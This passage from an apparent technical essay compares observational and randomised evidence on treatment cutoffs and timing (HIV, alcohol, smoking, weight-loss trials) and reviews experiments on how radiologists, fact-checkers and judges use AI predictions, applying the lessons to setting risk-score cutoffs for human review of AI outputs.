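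The direction of the result depended on the statistical adjustments. Among patients who began between 351 and 500, the early group had 137 deaths in 8,353 person-years (1.6 per 100), and the deferred group had 238 in 15,624 (1.5 per 100). Kitahata and colleagues say that the censoring makes a raw death rate for the deferred group meaningless. That is a reasonable objection, because adjustment can correct a misleading raw comparison. But without the raw rates, readers can check little except the adjustments themselves.

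Even a perfect analysis of these groups would not have shown whether to start at 350 or earlier. A quarter of the patients who started after their counts fell to 350 or below had counts below 228. Some of the harm the study attributed to waiting may therefore have come from waiting far past 350.

### The START trial

START (Strategic Timing of AntiRetroviral Treatment) enrolled 4,685 people with CD4 counts above 500 at 215 sites in 35 countries. Researchers randomly assigned 2,326 to start treatment at once and 2,359 to wait until their count fell to 350, they developed AIDS, or they had another reason to start, such as pregnancy (O'Connor, Vjecha and colleagues, 2017, *Effect of immediate initiation of antiretroviral therapy*).

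The main outcome combined serious AIDS-related illness, other serious illness and death from any cause. It occurred in 42 people who started treatment at once and 96 who waited. The hazard ratio was 0.43 (0.30 to 0.62), meaning that starting at once cut the risk by 57%. In May 2015, more than a year ahead of schedule, the monitoring board judged that the trial had answered its question and recommended offering treatment to everyone still waiting.

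Immediate treatment also reduced infections that doctors do not associate only with AIDS. O'Connor and colleagues found severe bacterial infections in 34 people who started at once and 86 who waited, a hazard ratio of 0.39 (0.26 to 0.57). Most of the trial's serious events happened while CD4 counts were still above 500. Waiting was less safe than a high CD4 count had seemed to indicate.

TEMPRANO, a smaller trial in Côte d'Ivoire, randomised 2,076 people and also found that immediate treatment was better. Its deferred group started treatment according to the World Health Organization's criteria at the time, which changed during the trial, so the trial did not compare immediate treatment with one fixed cutoff.

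Not all of START's participants followed their assigned rule either. About 30% of those assigned to wait started treatment earlier than the protocol allowed, according to *The per-protocol effect of immediate versus deferred antiretroviral therapy initiation*. This probably made the two groups' results more alike. Using the g-formula, the researchers estimated that if everyone had followed the protocol, 3.2% of those starting at once and 7.0% of those waiting would have had a serious event within five years. These estimates do not rest on randomisation alone, because the people who started early did not do so at random.

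Later follow-up suggests that some of the damage from waiting lasted. From 2016, when most of the people who had waited were on treatment, 113 people in that group had a serious event, compared with 89 in the group that started at once. Lundgren (2023), in *Long-term benefits from early antiretroviral therapy initiation in HIV infection*, reports a hazard ratio of 0.79 (0.60 to 1.04) for this period and 0.47 (0.34 to 0.65) for the years before. The later interval includes 1, which would mean no difference, so the evidence for lasting harm is weaker than the evidence for harm during the wait.

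### How close the records came

Cain's group and START both found that earlier treatment prevents serious illness, but START found a larger effect. The hazard ratio of 1.38 from Cain's group means that starting at 500 instead of 350 lowers the rate of AIDS or death by 28% (19% to 36%). START found a reduction of 57% (38% to 70%).

Part of this difference probably comes from the studies' different questions. Patients in Cain's analysis entered the comparison only when their count fell below 500, so the earliest rule was to start treatment at about that point. Half of START's participants had counts above 651 when they enrolled, and those assigned to immediate treatment started at enrolment. START's outcomes also included serious illnesses other than AIDS. The remaining difference could come from doctors treating sicker patients sooner for reasons missing from the records, which would make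 early treatment look less useful than it is.

Lodi, Phillips and colleagues (2019), in *Effect Estimates in Randomized Trials and Observational Studies*, set out a procedure for separating these explanations and applied it to START and the collection of cohorts Cain's group had used. Researchers first give both studies the same eligibility criteria, treatment rules, outcome and follow-up period. They then analyse both in the same way and test how much any remaining differences might matter. The team included people who had worked on each study, among them Hernán and several of START's leaders.

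The comparison should also use the same kind of effect for the trial and the records. A trial can measure the effect of assigning people to a rule, whether or not they follow it. Records contain no assignments, so they can show only the effect of following the rule, as *Target Trial Emulation to Improve Causal Inference from Observational Data* explains. For START, the estimates of 3.2% and 7.0% are therefore a better benchmark than the headline result.

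START recorded 12 deaths among people who started at once and 21 among those who waited, a hazard ratio of 0.58 (0.28 to 1.17). That interval is too wide to show which records study was right about deaths. It includes both Kitahata's estimate for patients above 500 and Cain's, which are 0.52 and 0.99 when inverted to compare starting early with waiting. Song, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *From CD4-Based Initiation to Treating All HIV-Infected Adults Immediately*, later pooled the cohort studies and found a risk ratio for death of 0.90 (0.82 to 0.99) for starting at 500 or above. That is much closer to Cain's estimate, but pooling does not remove a bias that the cohorts share.

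Whether doctors should have waited for START is a separate question. Franco and Saag, quoted by Geffen and Low, argued while the trial was running that waiting for randomised evidence could do harm. The result showed they were right about early treatment. But people who argued for early AZT in the 1990s also had plausible biological reasons, and Concorde found no benefit.

### Variety in the records

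The cohort studies were possible because doctors had started treatment at many different CD4 counts. The counts varied because guidelines changed over time and differed between countries, and because doctors and patients made their own decisions. For most cutoffs between 200 and 500, the records included people whose treatment had been consistent with starting at that cutoff, at least for a while.

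The records were weakest on whether to start treatment at counts above 500, the question START later answered. They had less data on patients who started at such high counts. Kitahata and colleagues report that the share of patients doing so peaked at 15% in 1999 and was below 10% by 2003. Lundgren and colleagues doubted that these patients resembled everyone else in care.

A log from software with one fixed cutoff violates positivity altogether, and copying the cases does not fix this. Suppose a company has always sent an agent's run to an engineer as soon as its risk score reached 0.8, and wants to know what a cutoff of 0.5 would do. The analyst assigns one copy of each run to each cutoff. Under the lower cutoff, a copy leaves the analysis as soon as its score reaches 0.5 without a review. The only copies left are of runs that never reached 0.5 and runs that jumped from below 0.5 to 0.8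 or more in a single step. Both cutoffs treat these runs identically, so the analyst cannot use them to estimate how the cutoffs' effects differ.

An operator that has changed its cutoff over the years can learn more from its records, as long as it did not change something else at the same time. Kitahata and colleagues could compare patients from the same calendar year because doctors in any one year were starting treatment at different counts. If a company lowered its cutoff on the day it released a new model, its log has no records of the same model under both cutoffs, so the effect of the cutoff can't be separated from the effect of the model.

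The HIV researchers also knew much more about outcomes than most operators do. Kitahata's team could look up deaths in national registries, whether or not a patient had started treatment. Few operators have similar records of outcomes for outputs that nobody reviewed, unless they run random audits.

An operator that runs a trial could follow the procedure of Lodi and colleagues and use its own log to answer the same question, provided that people had used some discretion over what to escalate. If the two answers agreed closely, the operator would have a reason to trust the log on similar questions, such as a slightly different cutoff for the same kind of work. If they disagreed, the operator would know not to rely on the log for the next decision.

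## Health trials that randomise the cutoff or the decision time

START compared two complete rules for beginning HIV treatment. Researchers studying drinking, smoking and weight loss have also randomised single parts of a rule, such as the cutoff. These studies are optimisation trials, which researchers run to choose the parts of a treatment plan before testing the finished plan. Dziak and Nahum-Shani describe a range of designs for such trials, a few of which researchers have used.

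### Two cutoffs

In the simplest design for the cannabis programme, everyone starts with the app. At week 4, the researchers randomly assign each participant a cutoff of either one or two app uses a week. Participants who fall below their cutoff are offered coaching, and the rest continue with the app alone. The researchers compare the average outcomes of the two cutoff groups at week 10.

As with the refund claims, the choice of cutoff matters only for cases between the two values, which here are people who use the app at least once but less than twice a week. If they make up 20% of participants, and coaching would reduce their cannabis use by one day a week, the arms will differ by only 0.2 days a week on average. Dziak and Nahum-Shani point out that researchers planning such a trial need to consider the effect of choosing a cutoff, which is usually much smaller than the effect of the coaching.

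The researchers have to compare everyone in one arm with everyone in the other. It is tempting to look only at the nonresponders, since they are the ones who get coaching, but the two arms define nonresponders differently. Suppose each arm has 100 people and coaching does nothing at all:

| App uses a week | People in each arm | Average fall in cannabis use (days a week) |
|---|---|---|
| Less than one | 20 | 1 |
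| One or more, but less than two | 20 | 2 |
| Two or more | 60 | 3 |

With a cutoff of one, the 20 nonresponders improve by 1 day on average and the 80 responders by 2.75 days. With a cutoff of two, the 40 nonresponders improve by 1.5 days and the 60 responders by 3 days. Both averages rise because the higher cutoff reclassifies 20 responders as nonresponders, and these 20 improved less than the other responders but more than the original nonresponders. Nobody's own improvement has changed, and the average for the whole arm is 2.4 days under either cutoff.

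Knowing the cutoff can also change how people behave. A participant who doesn't want a coach might open the app more often to stay above the cutoff. If the finished programme will tell people their cutoff, the trial should probably tell them too.

### Two or more decision times

Researchers can compare decision times by keeping the cutoff fixed and randomising people to a decision at week 2 or week 4. Both arms begin with the app, and the researchers again compare everyone in each arm.

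With four candidate times, researchers can use four arms or randomise repeatedly. In the repeated design, everyone is randomly assigned at week 2 to "decide now" or "decide later". Those assigned to "decide now" are offered coaching if their app use is below the cutoff. The others are randomised again at week 4, and those still waiting are randomised again at week 6. Anyone still waiting at week 8 gets their decision then. Because people can be randomised more than once, this design counts as a SMART.

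Even odds at each draw produce very uneven groups. Half of the participants have their decision at week 2, which leaves half for week 4, when half of those (25% of the total) have theirs. Another 12.5% follow at week 6, and the last 12.5% at week 8. To get equal groups, the chance of "decide now" has to rise as the number of people waiting falls. For a trial of 400 people:

| Week | Chance of "decide now", even odds | People | Chance of "decide now", equal groups | People |
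|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 200 | 1/4 | 100 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 100 | 1/3 | 100 |
| 6 | 1/2 | 50 | 1/2 | 100 |
| 8 | Certain | 50 | Certain | 100 |

In general, with *K* possible times, equal groups need a chance of 1/(*K* − *j* + 1) at the *j*th time.

The better allocation depends on the question. Even odds suit researchers who mainly want to know whether to decide at week 2 or later, because each side of that comparison has 200 people. With equal groups, the split would be 100 and 300, and the margin of error would be about 15% wider. Equal groups are better for comparing week 6 with week 8, because even odds leave only 50 people on each side and make the margin of error about 41% wider. Even odds also affect what "later" means, since half of the people in that group have their decision at week 4.

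A trial with four small groups may not show clearly which time is best. Dziak and Nahum-Shani suggest fitting a curve, such as a quadratic, across all four groups and reading the best time from it. A straight line would not work, because its best value always falls at the earliest or latest time.

The researchers could create the same groups with a single four-way randomisation at the start. They would then have to choose whether to tell people their decision time. Someone who expects a check at week 2 may try harder in the first two weeks than someone who expects one at week 8.

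### Acting early or judging accurately

A later decision uses better information but delays help. Suppose 40 of 100 participants will do badly without coaching. At week 2, the cutoff picks out 24 of the 40, along with 18 people who would have been fine. At week 4, it picks out 32 of the 40 and only 10 of the others. The coaches see 42 people either way, so the cost is the same, but the week 4 decision classifies 82% of participants correctly, compared with 66% at week 2.

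If coaching works equally well at both times, week 4 is the better choice. But suppose it works for half of the people who need it at week 2 and only a third at week 4, because some have lost interest by then. The early decision then helps 12 people and the late one about 11. The late decision helps more people only if coaching at week 4 works for more than 12 of the 32, or 37.5%.

Records of people who had only the app can show how many of those 40 each decision would find, but not how well coaching works at week 2 or week 4. They therefore cannot show whether the most predictive time is too late.

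Changing the decision time can also change how many people get extra help. If a smoking programme defines nonresponse as more than two lapses in total, a later check gives people more time to lapse, so more of them will get extra help. The timing also affects how much help people have had when researchers measure the outcome. If they measure it at week 10, people who started coaching at week 2 have had eight weeks of it, and people who started at week 8 have had two. An advantage for the early group might mean that early coaching works better, or only that late coaching has not had time to work. Dziak and Nahum-Shani recommend repeated follow-ups to tell these apart.

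### Cutoff and time in one trial

The best cutoff may depend on the decision time. A factorial trial can test this by assigning each person both a cutoff and a time. With two of each there are four groups, and 400 people would give 100 in each. Suppose the average falls in cannabis use, in days a week, are:

| | Cutoff of one use | Cutoff of two uses |
|---|---|---|
| Decision at week 2 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
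| Decision at week 4 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

Averaged over both times, the higher cutoff is better by 0.3 days (2.4 against 2.1). Averaged over both cutoffs, week 2 is better by 0.1 days (2.3 against 2.2). Both comparisons use the same 400 people, with 200 on each side.

The most useful result, which the averages hide, is that week 2 is 0.4 days better than week 4 with the higher cutoff but 0.2 days worse with the lower one. Two separate trials could easily have missed this. A team that started with a cutoff of one would have found week 4 better, kept that week, and then found no difference between the cutoffs. It would have ended up with an improvement of 2.2 days without trying the combination that gives 2.6.

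Both cutoffs have to make sense at both times. Five app uses in total is harder to reach by week 2 than by week 4, so Dziak and Nahum-Shani recommend using a weekly average. They also warn against adding too many options. With three measures of nonresponse, two cutoffs and four times, a trial of 400 people would have 24 groups of about 17 each.

Researchers may also be unsure what kind of help to offer. In a hybrid design, they first randomise everyone to a cutoff and a time, and later re-randomise the nonresponders to, say, moderate or intensive coaching. They can fairly compare the two kinds of coaching among nonresponders alone, because they re-randomise these people after classifying them. But the cutoffs determine how many people are in that comparison. If 20% of participants fall below the lower cutoff and 40% below the higher one, only 120 of the 400 are re-randomised, and two-thirds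 of them come from the arms with the higher cutoff.

### ExTENd: two heavy drinking days or five

The ExTENd trial randomised a cutoff among people with alcohol dependence. Everyone started on naltrexone, a drug that blocks some of the pleasure of drinking. Nahum-Shani, Ertefaie and colleagues (2017), in *A SMART Data Analysis Method for Constructing Adaptive Treatment Strategies*, analysed data from 250 participants. Chance set each person's definition of nonresponse at either two or five heavy drinking days during the first eight weeks. (A heavy drinking day meant at least four drinks for a woman or five for a man.)

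Researchers checked on participants every week from week 2. As soon as someone reached their limit, researchers counted them as a nonresponder and randomised them either to add in-person counselling to the naltrexone or to replace the drug with counselling. Researchers counted people who had not reached their limit by week 8 as responders and randomised them to naltrexone alone or naltrexone with regular telephone support. With two cutoffs, two options for nonresponders and two for responders, the trial contained eight complete treatment plans.

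The outcome was the share of days without alcohol over 24 weeks. Nahum-Shani and colleagues used Q-learning, which first estimates the best follow-up treatment for responders and for nonresponders, then compares the cutoffs as if everyone would go on to get the best treatment for their group. The coefficient for the cutoff was 0.01, with a 90% interval from −0.02 to 0.03. Because the analysis coded the two cutoffs as −1 and +1, the difference between them is twice the coefficient. For someone with an average drinking history, the five-day cutoff led to about 2 percentage points more alcohol-free days, with an interval from 4 points fewer to 6 points more. Over 24 weeks, that is about three extra alcohol-free days, with a plausible range from seven fewer to ten more.

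Nahum-Shani and colleagues call this inconclusive. The best of the eight plans used the five-day cutoff, with an estimated 78% of days free of alcohol, but that is not much evidence for the cutoff. One plan had to come first, and it would have used one cutoff or the other even if they were equally good. ExTENd's designers also chose its sample size to compare the two treatments for nonresponders, not the two cutoffs.

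Although the result is close to zero, a clinic that accepted the remaining uncertainty would have a reason to prefer the five-day cutoff, because it sends fewer people to in-person counselling and so costs less.

ExTENd randomised only the cutoff, but changing the cutoff also changed when people got help. Someone with one heavy drinking day a week would reach a limit of two in week 2 and a limit of five in week 5. The comparison therefore combines the effect of helping more people with the effect of helping some of them sooner. The same would be true for an AI agent that software scores at every step, because a lower cutoff would send more runs to human review and interrupt many of them earlier.

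### BestFIT: session 3 or session 7

BestFIT is the largest trial of decision times with a published result on timing. Sherwood, Crain and colleagues (2021), in *BestFIT Sequential Multiple Assignment Randomized Trial Results*, enrolled 468 adults with obesity in a programme of 20 weekly sessions with a weight-loss coach. They randomly assigned 233 people to be assessed at session 3 and 235 at session 7. Those who had lost too little weight were randomised again, either to receive free prepared meals on top of the programme or to switch to a therapy that teaches people to tolerate cravings and discomfort. Everyone else continued as before.

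The researchers chose the two sessions based on earlier trials. In those trials, people who had lost less than 2.5% of their weight by session 3, or less than 5% by session 7, were unlikely to have lost 10% at six months. The researchers thought session 3 might be early enough to help people but too early to judge them correctly, and that by session 7 some might already feel that trying was futile.

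The timing of the assessment made almost no difference to weight loss. Averaged over the measurements at 6 and 18 months, people lost 16.6 lb with the early assessment and 16.7 lb with the late one, a difference of 0.1 lb (95% interval −2.4 to 2.3). Participants weighed about 225 lb at the start, so the interval excludes an advantage of much more than 1% of body weight for either time.

This analysis adjusted for the result of the assessment, such as whether a person counted as a responder. That adjustment is questionable because the timing of the assessment affects its result, but the unadjusted averages are also close. At 6 months, the early arm had lost 21.7 lb and the late arm 22.5 lb. At 18 months, the losses were 12.0 lb and 11.5 lb.

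BestFIT does not isolate the effect of timing, because the cutoff changed along with it. With weekly sessions, a 2.5% weight loss by session 3 is about 1.25% a week, while a 5% loss by session 7 is about 0.83% a week, so the earlier assessment was also stricter. This pairing was reasonable, because a 2.5% loss would be a poor result by session 7. But separating the two effects would take a factorial trial, with a demanding and a lenient weekly rate at each session.

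The result also does not rule out that early help is better than late help. Everyone who did poorly moved to one of the two new treatments, so nobody stayed on the original programme for comparison. If neither treatment was better than the original programme, the timing could hardly have mattered. Alternatively, early treatment might have helped some people while mistaken early judgements held others back.

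Sherwood and colleagues found larger differences within smaller groups. Among people who received the meals, those assessed early lost 4.5 lb more than those assessed late (0.3 to 8.6), but among responders, those assessed late lost 4.3 lb more (0.9 to 7.8). The researchers suggest that a promising plan would identify people at session 3, possibly offer them meals, and perhaps check everyone again later.

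These comparisons have the same flaw as the comparison of nonresponders in the cannabis example. Someone who has lost 3% by session 3 and then stalls at 4% is a responder in the early arm but a nonresponder in the late arm. The reverse is true of someone who has lost 2% by session 3 and 6% by session 7. The early arm's responders therefore include people who will stall, and its nonresponders include people who are about to do well. Even if the timing affected nobody's weight, early nonresponders would tend to look better than late ones, and early responders worse.

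The results among responders give good reason to suspect that this happened. Both groups of responders had the same programme throughout, and neither they nor their coaches knew which assessment they had been assigned. The 4.3 lb difference between them must therefore come from sorting or chance. Sorting could also explain much of the 4.5 lb difference among people who received meals. Some of that difference may be real, because the early group could have meals for 17 weeks and the late group for only 13, but we cannot tell how much from this comparison.

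### How rarely researchers have randomised timing

In *Optimizing adaptive stepped-care interventions to change adults’ health behaviors*, Roddy, Pfammatter and Mayberry (2023) found 22 projects, published up to December 2022, that tested rules for changing adults' treatment according to their progress. Thirteen of these had published a protocol but no results. Researchers set the first change of treatment between 2 and 14 weeks, but only two projects randomised that time. None used a factorial design to test parts of a rule. Most of the completed studies found little difference between the plans they compared.

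Two projects, BestFIT and PLUTO, randomised the decision time. PLUTO randomised 636 smokers eligible for lung cancer screening to an assessment after either 4 or 8 weeks of telephone coaching and nicotine replacement (Fu, Rothman and colleagues, 2023, *Optimizing Longitudinal Tobacco Cessation Treatment in Lung Cancer Screening*). Anyone who had smoked at all in the previous seven days counted as a nonresponder. Because this definition was the same at both times, PLUTO can separate the effect of timing from that of the cutoff, which BestFIT can't. However, the main paper does not report the comparison of the two times.

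The reported results suggest that the timing may not have mattered much. The trial randomised nonresponders to continue as before or to get a referral to a pharmacist who could prescribe other drugs as well. Among those with follow-up data, 17.8% of the referral group quit smoking for at least six months, compared with 16.4% of the group without a referral. Fewer than half of the people offered a referral accepted it. Because the referral made so little difference on average, starting it four weeks earlier would be unlikely to make much more.

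A small trial with teenagers suggests the opposite. Roddy and colleagues did not include studies limited to children or adolescents. *Critical Decision Points for Augmenting Interpersonal Psychotherapy for Depressed Adolescents* (2019) reports on 40 patients aged 12 to 17 who began a 16-week course of talking therapy. Researchers randomly assigned each patient to a decision about extra treatment at week 4 or week 8. Patients who had not improved enough by then were randomly assigned again, either to have therapy twice a week or to add the antidepressant fluoxetine. Symptoms of depression fell more among patients whose decision came at week 4.

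Meredith Gunlicks-Stoessel and colleagues, quoted by Psychiatric News (2018), wrote that waiting too long could prolong a patient's symptoms and adding treatment too soon could cause needless side effects. Their result favours acting early, but with about 20 patients per arm, a few unusual cases could have changed it. The result does not contradict BestFIT, since depression in teenagers and obesity in adults may well need different timing.

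### Randomising the help itself

Researchers can also randomise who gets help, regardless of score, and work out the rule afterwards. One design from Dziak and Nahum-Shani randomly assigns each participant to "rescue" or "wait" at weeks 2, 4, 6 and 8, until they have been offered coaching. Participants assigned to "rescue" are offered coaching even if they are doing well, whereas "decide now" leads to an offer only for people below the cutoff.

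Because some people at every level of app use get coaching and others don't, the researchers can estimate what coaching achieves at each level and look for a cutoff among all the levels instead of comparing just two. They can also check whether another measure, such as cannabis use, would be a better guide. But some people who need help have to wait for it, and others get help they don't need, which may be unethical or impractical. Splitting the participants by level also leaves few people for each comparison, so Dziak and Nahum-Shani treat the results as exploratory.

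Micro-randomised trials apply this idea to decisions that recur within hours. Nahum-Shani, Dziak and Wetter (2022), in *MCMTC*, describe a hypothetical app that asks people giving up smoking, four times a day, how strong their urge to smoke is. Unless the user is driving, the app then has a 50% chance of sending a prompt with a suggestion such as deep breathing. The outcome is whether the person smokes in the next three hours. A four-week trial with 100 users would have up to 11,200 randomisations, and each user would provide many moments with a prompt and many without.

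For an urge of strength *s*, the effect of a prompt is

*β*(*s*) = P(lapse | prompt, urge = *s*) − P(lapse | no prompt, urge = *s*),

and a negative number means that the prompt helps. Invented results might look like this:

| Urge | Share of moments | Lapses without a prompt | Lapses with a prompt | *β* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60% | 2% | 3% | +1 point |
| Moderate | 25% | 8% | 8% | 0 |
| High | 15% | 25% | 17% | −8 points |

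Across all moments, prompts reduce lapses by only 0.6 percentage points, but all of the benefit comes from moments of high urge. At low urge, prompts do slight harm, perhaps by reminding people of cigarettes. The cutoff should therefore be set at a high level of urge. High urges are also the rarest, so researchers sometimes vary the chance of a prompt with the level of urge to get enough data at each level.

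Micro-randomised trials measure what happens in the few hours after each randomisation. A SMART might measure whether people are still not smoking six months later, and the two outcomes can favour different rules. Earlier prompts also affect how users respond to later ones. Users in this trial get a prompt at half of all eligible moments, and some will start to ignore them. If the finished app sends prompts only when the urge is high, it will send far fewer, and each one may work better than it did in the trial.

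Some trials randomise both infrequent and frequent decisions. In a weight-loss study described in *Design of Experiments with Sequential Randomizations on Multiple Timescales* (2023), researchers assessed participants repeatedly and re-randomised each person the first time they counted as a nonresponder. The frequent randomisations began for that person only after this.

d3center uses the term "event-triggered" for treatment plans in which continuous monitoring determines when treatment changes. These resemble an agent run that goes to an engineer as soon as its score reaches the cutoff. Dziak and Nahum-Shani restrict their designs to plans with a single decision time, and leave plans that can offer help at any of several times to further research.

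## Randomised studies of people reviewing AI outputs

Lowering a review cutoff gives reviewers more cases, and the added cases are less likely to be wrong. If 300 of the 1,000 highest-scoring refund claims are wrong, 30% of the claims the retailer's employees review today need correcting. With the cutoff at 0.5, they would review 3,000 claims, of which 500, or about 17%, are wrong. Experiments that measured what radiologists, fact-checkers and judges do with a computer's predictions give some idea of how reviewers would respond to that change.

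### Radiologists and uncertain predictions

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients. Most read X-rays from 60 patients, 15 under each of four conditions: with an AI system's estimated probability of each disease, with the patient's clinical history, with both, or with neither. The order of the conditions was random. The researchers compared the radiologists' answers with the average judgement of five chest specialists.

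The AI system, an image classifier from 2019, was more accurate on its own than 78% of the radiologists. Yet seeing its predictions did not make the radiologists more accurate on average, even though their estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident that a disease was absent and reduced it when the AI was uncertain.

The researchers traced this to two mistakes. The first was giving the AI too little weight. Leaving out a constant term, their best-fitting model of how radiologists changed their minds is

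log *O*<sub>after</sub> = 0.26 × log *R* + 0.87 × log *O*<sub>before</sub>.

*O*<sub>before</sub> and *O*<sub>after</sub> are a radiologist's estimated odds of the disease before and after seeing the AI's prediction, and *R* is the factor by which the prediction alone should change the odds. Someone who weighed independent evidence correctly would replace both 0.26 and 0.87 with 1. For example, if a radiologist thinks a disease is 50% likely and the AI's prediction should multiply the odds by ten, the correct new estimate is 91%, but the equation gives about 65%.

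The radiologists' second mistake was treating the AI's prediction as an independent second opinion, although it was based on the same X-ray. When the predicted probability of disease was between 20% and 60%, they tended to raise their own estimates, but given what they had already seen in the image, they should on average have lowered them.

Agarwal and colleagues then calculated the best way to divide patients between the AI alone, a radiologist alone, and a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. They valued a radiologist's time at $10 a patient. For cloudy areas in the lung, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. As that cost rises, the share of cases that should go to a radiologist grows to about half, and in most of those cases the radiologist should not see the prediction.

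Before choosing a cutoff, an operator should therefore decide whether reviewers will see the score. If it sends uncertain outputs to people, they will be reviewing the kind of case in which radiologists did worse when they saw the prediction.

The calculation assumes that radiologists given only cases selected by the AI's score would read them as well as they read the unselected cases in the experiment. The researchers warn that dividing up cases may change how difficult people expect them to be. Two of the researchers later tested similar predictions on a different task.

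### Predicting the effect of a cutoff

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) asked 1,501 adults in the United States to judge 30 statements each as true or false. The statements came from a database based on Wikipedia. Participants could search the web, and they earned more for accurate answers. They also saw an estimate from GPT-4o of the chance that the statement was true, adjusted so that, for example, about 70% of the statements given a 70% chance were true.

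From these answers the researchers estimated a curve,

*V*(*x*) = P(the person is right | the AI's estimate is *x*).

Here *V*(*x*) is a person's accuracy, whereas in the value of a rule *V* stood for an average loss. Without a person, software would choose the likelier answer and be right with probability max(*x*, 1 − *x*). Review therefore improves accuracy wherever *V*(*x*) is higher than that probability.

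When the AI's estimate was 50%, people were right 62% of the time, 12 percentage points more often than the AI. When the estimate was below 33% or above 69%, they did worse than the AI, even though they could see its estimate and follow it. The most accurate rule therefore has two cutoffs, and people judge only the statements with estimates between them.

Those cutoffs leave out the cost of people's time. A review costs the retailer $2 and an error costs $40, so a review is worth paying for only if it raises the chance of a correct decision by at least 5 percentage points. When the AI's estimated chance of being right was 57%, people were right about 64% of the time, a gain of 7 points. The gain reached zero at an estimate of 69%. If it shrinks steadily in between, it falls to 5 points at about 60%, which should be the upper cutoff.

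*A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2024) used the curve to predict the accuracy of five policies. In a preregistered second stage, a new group of 2,000 people then judged eight statements under each policy, in random order.

| What people judge | What they see from the AI | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
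| Uncertain statements only | Its estimate | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| Uncertain statements only | No individual estimates | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| All statements | Its estimate | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| All statements | One of three levels | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| All statements | No individual estimates | 67.3% | 68.9% |

The accuracy of each policy covers every statement, including those that software decided. Software alone would have been right 73.3% of the time.

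The first and third policies differ only in which statements go to people, so comparing them is a randomised test of a pair of cutoffs against reviewing everything. The cutoffs raised accuracy by 2.6 points and reduced the time people spent from about 45 seconds a statement to 20, averaged over all statements. This was an online experiment with volunteers rather than a deployed system with its own staff, but it shows that reviewing more statements can lower accuracy.

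It also tests whether people judge a case differently when the cases around it change. The first policy gave people only uncertain statements, while the third mixed these with easier ones. The researchers used people's accuracy on the uncertain statements under the third policy to predict an accuracy of 74.8% under the first. The measured accuracy was 74.9%, which suggests that the mix made little difference.

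The prediction for people with no help from the AI was 1.6 points too low, probably because the statements the AI was confident about were also easier for people. An operator should therefore measure its reviewers' accuracy across the whole range of scores, because their results on uncertain outputs may not apply to the rest.

People spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it as certainly true than when it gave a 50% chance of being true. This reduced their accuracy only slightly, and overconfidence reduced it more. Of the statements that first-stage participants rated as definitely false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting people's overconfidence would raise their accuracy by 1.7 points, while getting them to weight the AI's estimate properly would raise it by only 0.1 points.

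The radiologists, by contrast, trusted the AI too little. The researchers suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice. Whatever the reason, an operator can't assume that a curve measured on volunteers will hold for its own employees.

In a version of the paper from August 2026, they recalculated the best policy for GPT-5.6 Sol with web search, which got 86.4% of statements right. The cutoffs stay at 33% and 69% because they depend on the curve for people. But far fewer statements fall between them:

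| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Share of statements sent to people | 45.5% | 13.9% |
| Overall gain in accuracy from review | 2.3 points | 0.4 points |
| Gain per reviewed statement | 5.1 points | 2.9 points |
| Value per review if an error costs $40 | $2.02 | $1.15 |

The last two rows follow from the first two. A $2 review would just about break even with GPT-4o but would lose money on average with GPT-5.6 Sol, unless the operator narrowed the range it sends to people. These results are calculated from the 2024 curve, and no one judged statements alongside the newer model. Some of the labels used as correct answers are also wrong or ambiguous, which explained 12 of the 20 apparent errors by the newer model that the researchers checked.

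### A risk score shown to a judge at random

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,891 first-arrest cases in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to require cash bail or release the person without a deposit. In a random half of the cases, the judge saw scores from the Public Safety Assessment, a formula based on age and criminal history, and a recommendation based on those scores. The scores rate the risks that the person will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime.

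The researchers counted a decision as wrong if the judge released someone who then committed a new crime, or required cash bail from someone who would not have committed one if released. No one can observe the second kind of error in any single case because of selective labels.

Randomisation lets researchers measure the change in these errors without knowing their total. Suppose each group has 1,000 cases and about the same unknown number of people who would commit no crime if released. The judge releases 550 people who commit no crime without the score, and 570 with it. With the score, the judge must have imposed about 20 fewer unnecessary bail requirements, whatever the total was.

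An operator could use the same method when reviewers block outputs and so never learn whether those outputs would have caused harm. The operator would show reviewers the risk score in a random half of cases, then count the harmless and harmful outputs they release in each half. The method requires that the score affects the outcome only through the reviewer's decision.

Seeing the recommendation made the judge agree with it about 5.6 percentage points more often, but did not significantly change the rate of wrong decisions. Following the recommendation automatically would have led to more unnecessary cash bail. If unnecessary bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new crime, the data support preferring the judge's own decisions to the formula's. At lower ratios, the data are inconclusive.

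Whether the judge saw the score was random at every level of risk, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could search afterwards for the best rule for when to show it. Under the best rule they found, the judge sees the score only when the risks of missing court and of a new crime are both fairly high and the formula also produces a violence warning. They estimate that this rule would reduce the share of wrong decisions by about one percentage point compared with never showing the score.

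The gain is small, and the analysis uses interim data from about 40% of the trial's cases. The design is more useful to an operator than the result, but the judge decided every case in both groups, so the experiment can't show whether some cases could be decided without human review.

### Rare errors and longer queues

In visual searches, such as looking for weapons in X-rays of luggage, people tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. If it also applies to reviewing refund claims, adding 2,000 mostly correct claims to the queue could make employees less likely to notice the wrong ones. Reviewing those claims loses money if the catch rate falls below 68%.

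The fact-checking experiment is reassuring about changes in the mix of cases, but only where errors are common. GPT-4o's preferred answer was wrong for about 27% of all statements, and for at least 31% of those in the uncertain range. We can infer little from that range about reviewers who see one error in 50 outputs. An operator whose AI system is that accurate should measure the catch rate at a realistic error rate, because a test set with many errors could make its reviewers look more alert than they are.

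None of these experiments tested a longer queue either. The fact-checkers judged eight statements under each policy, however many the policy would have sent them in practice. The radiologists had no time limit. They worked faster as they got used to the software, with no detectable change in the quality of their diagnoses, but this doesn't show how well they would do with three times as many cases to finish in a day.

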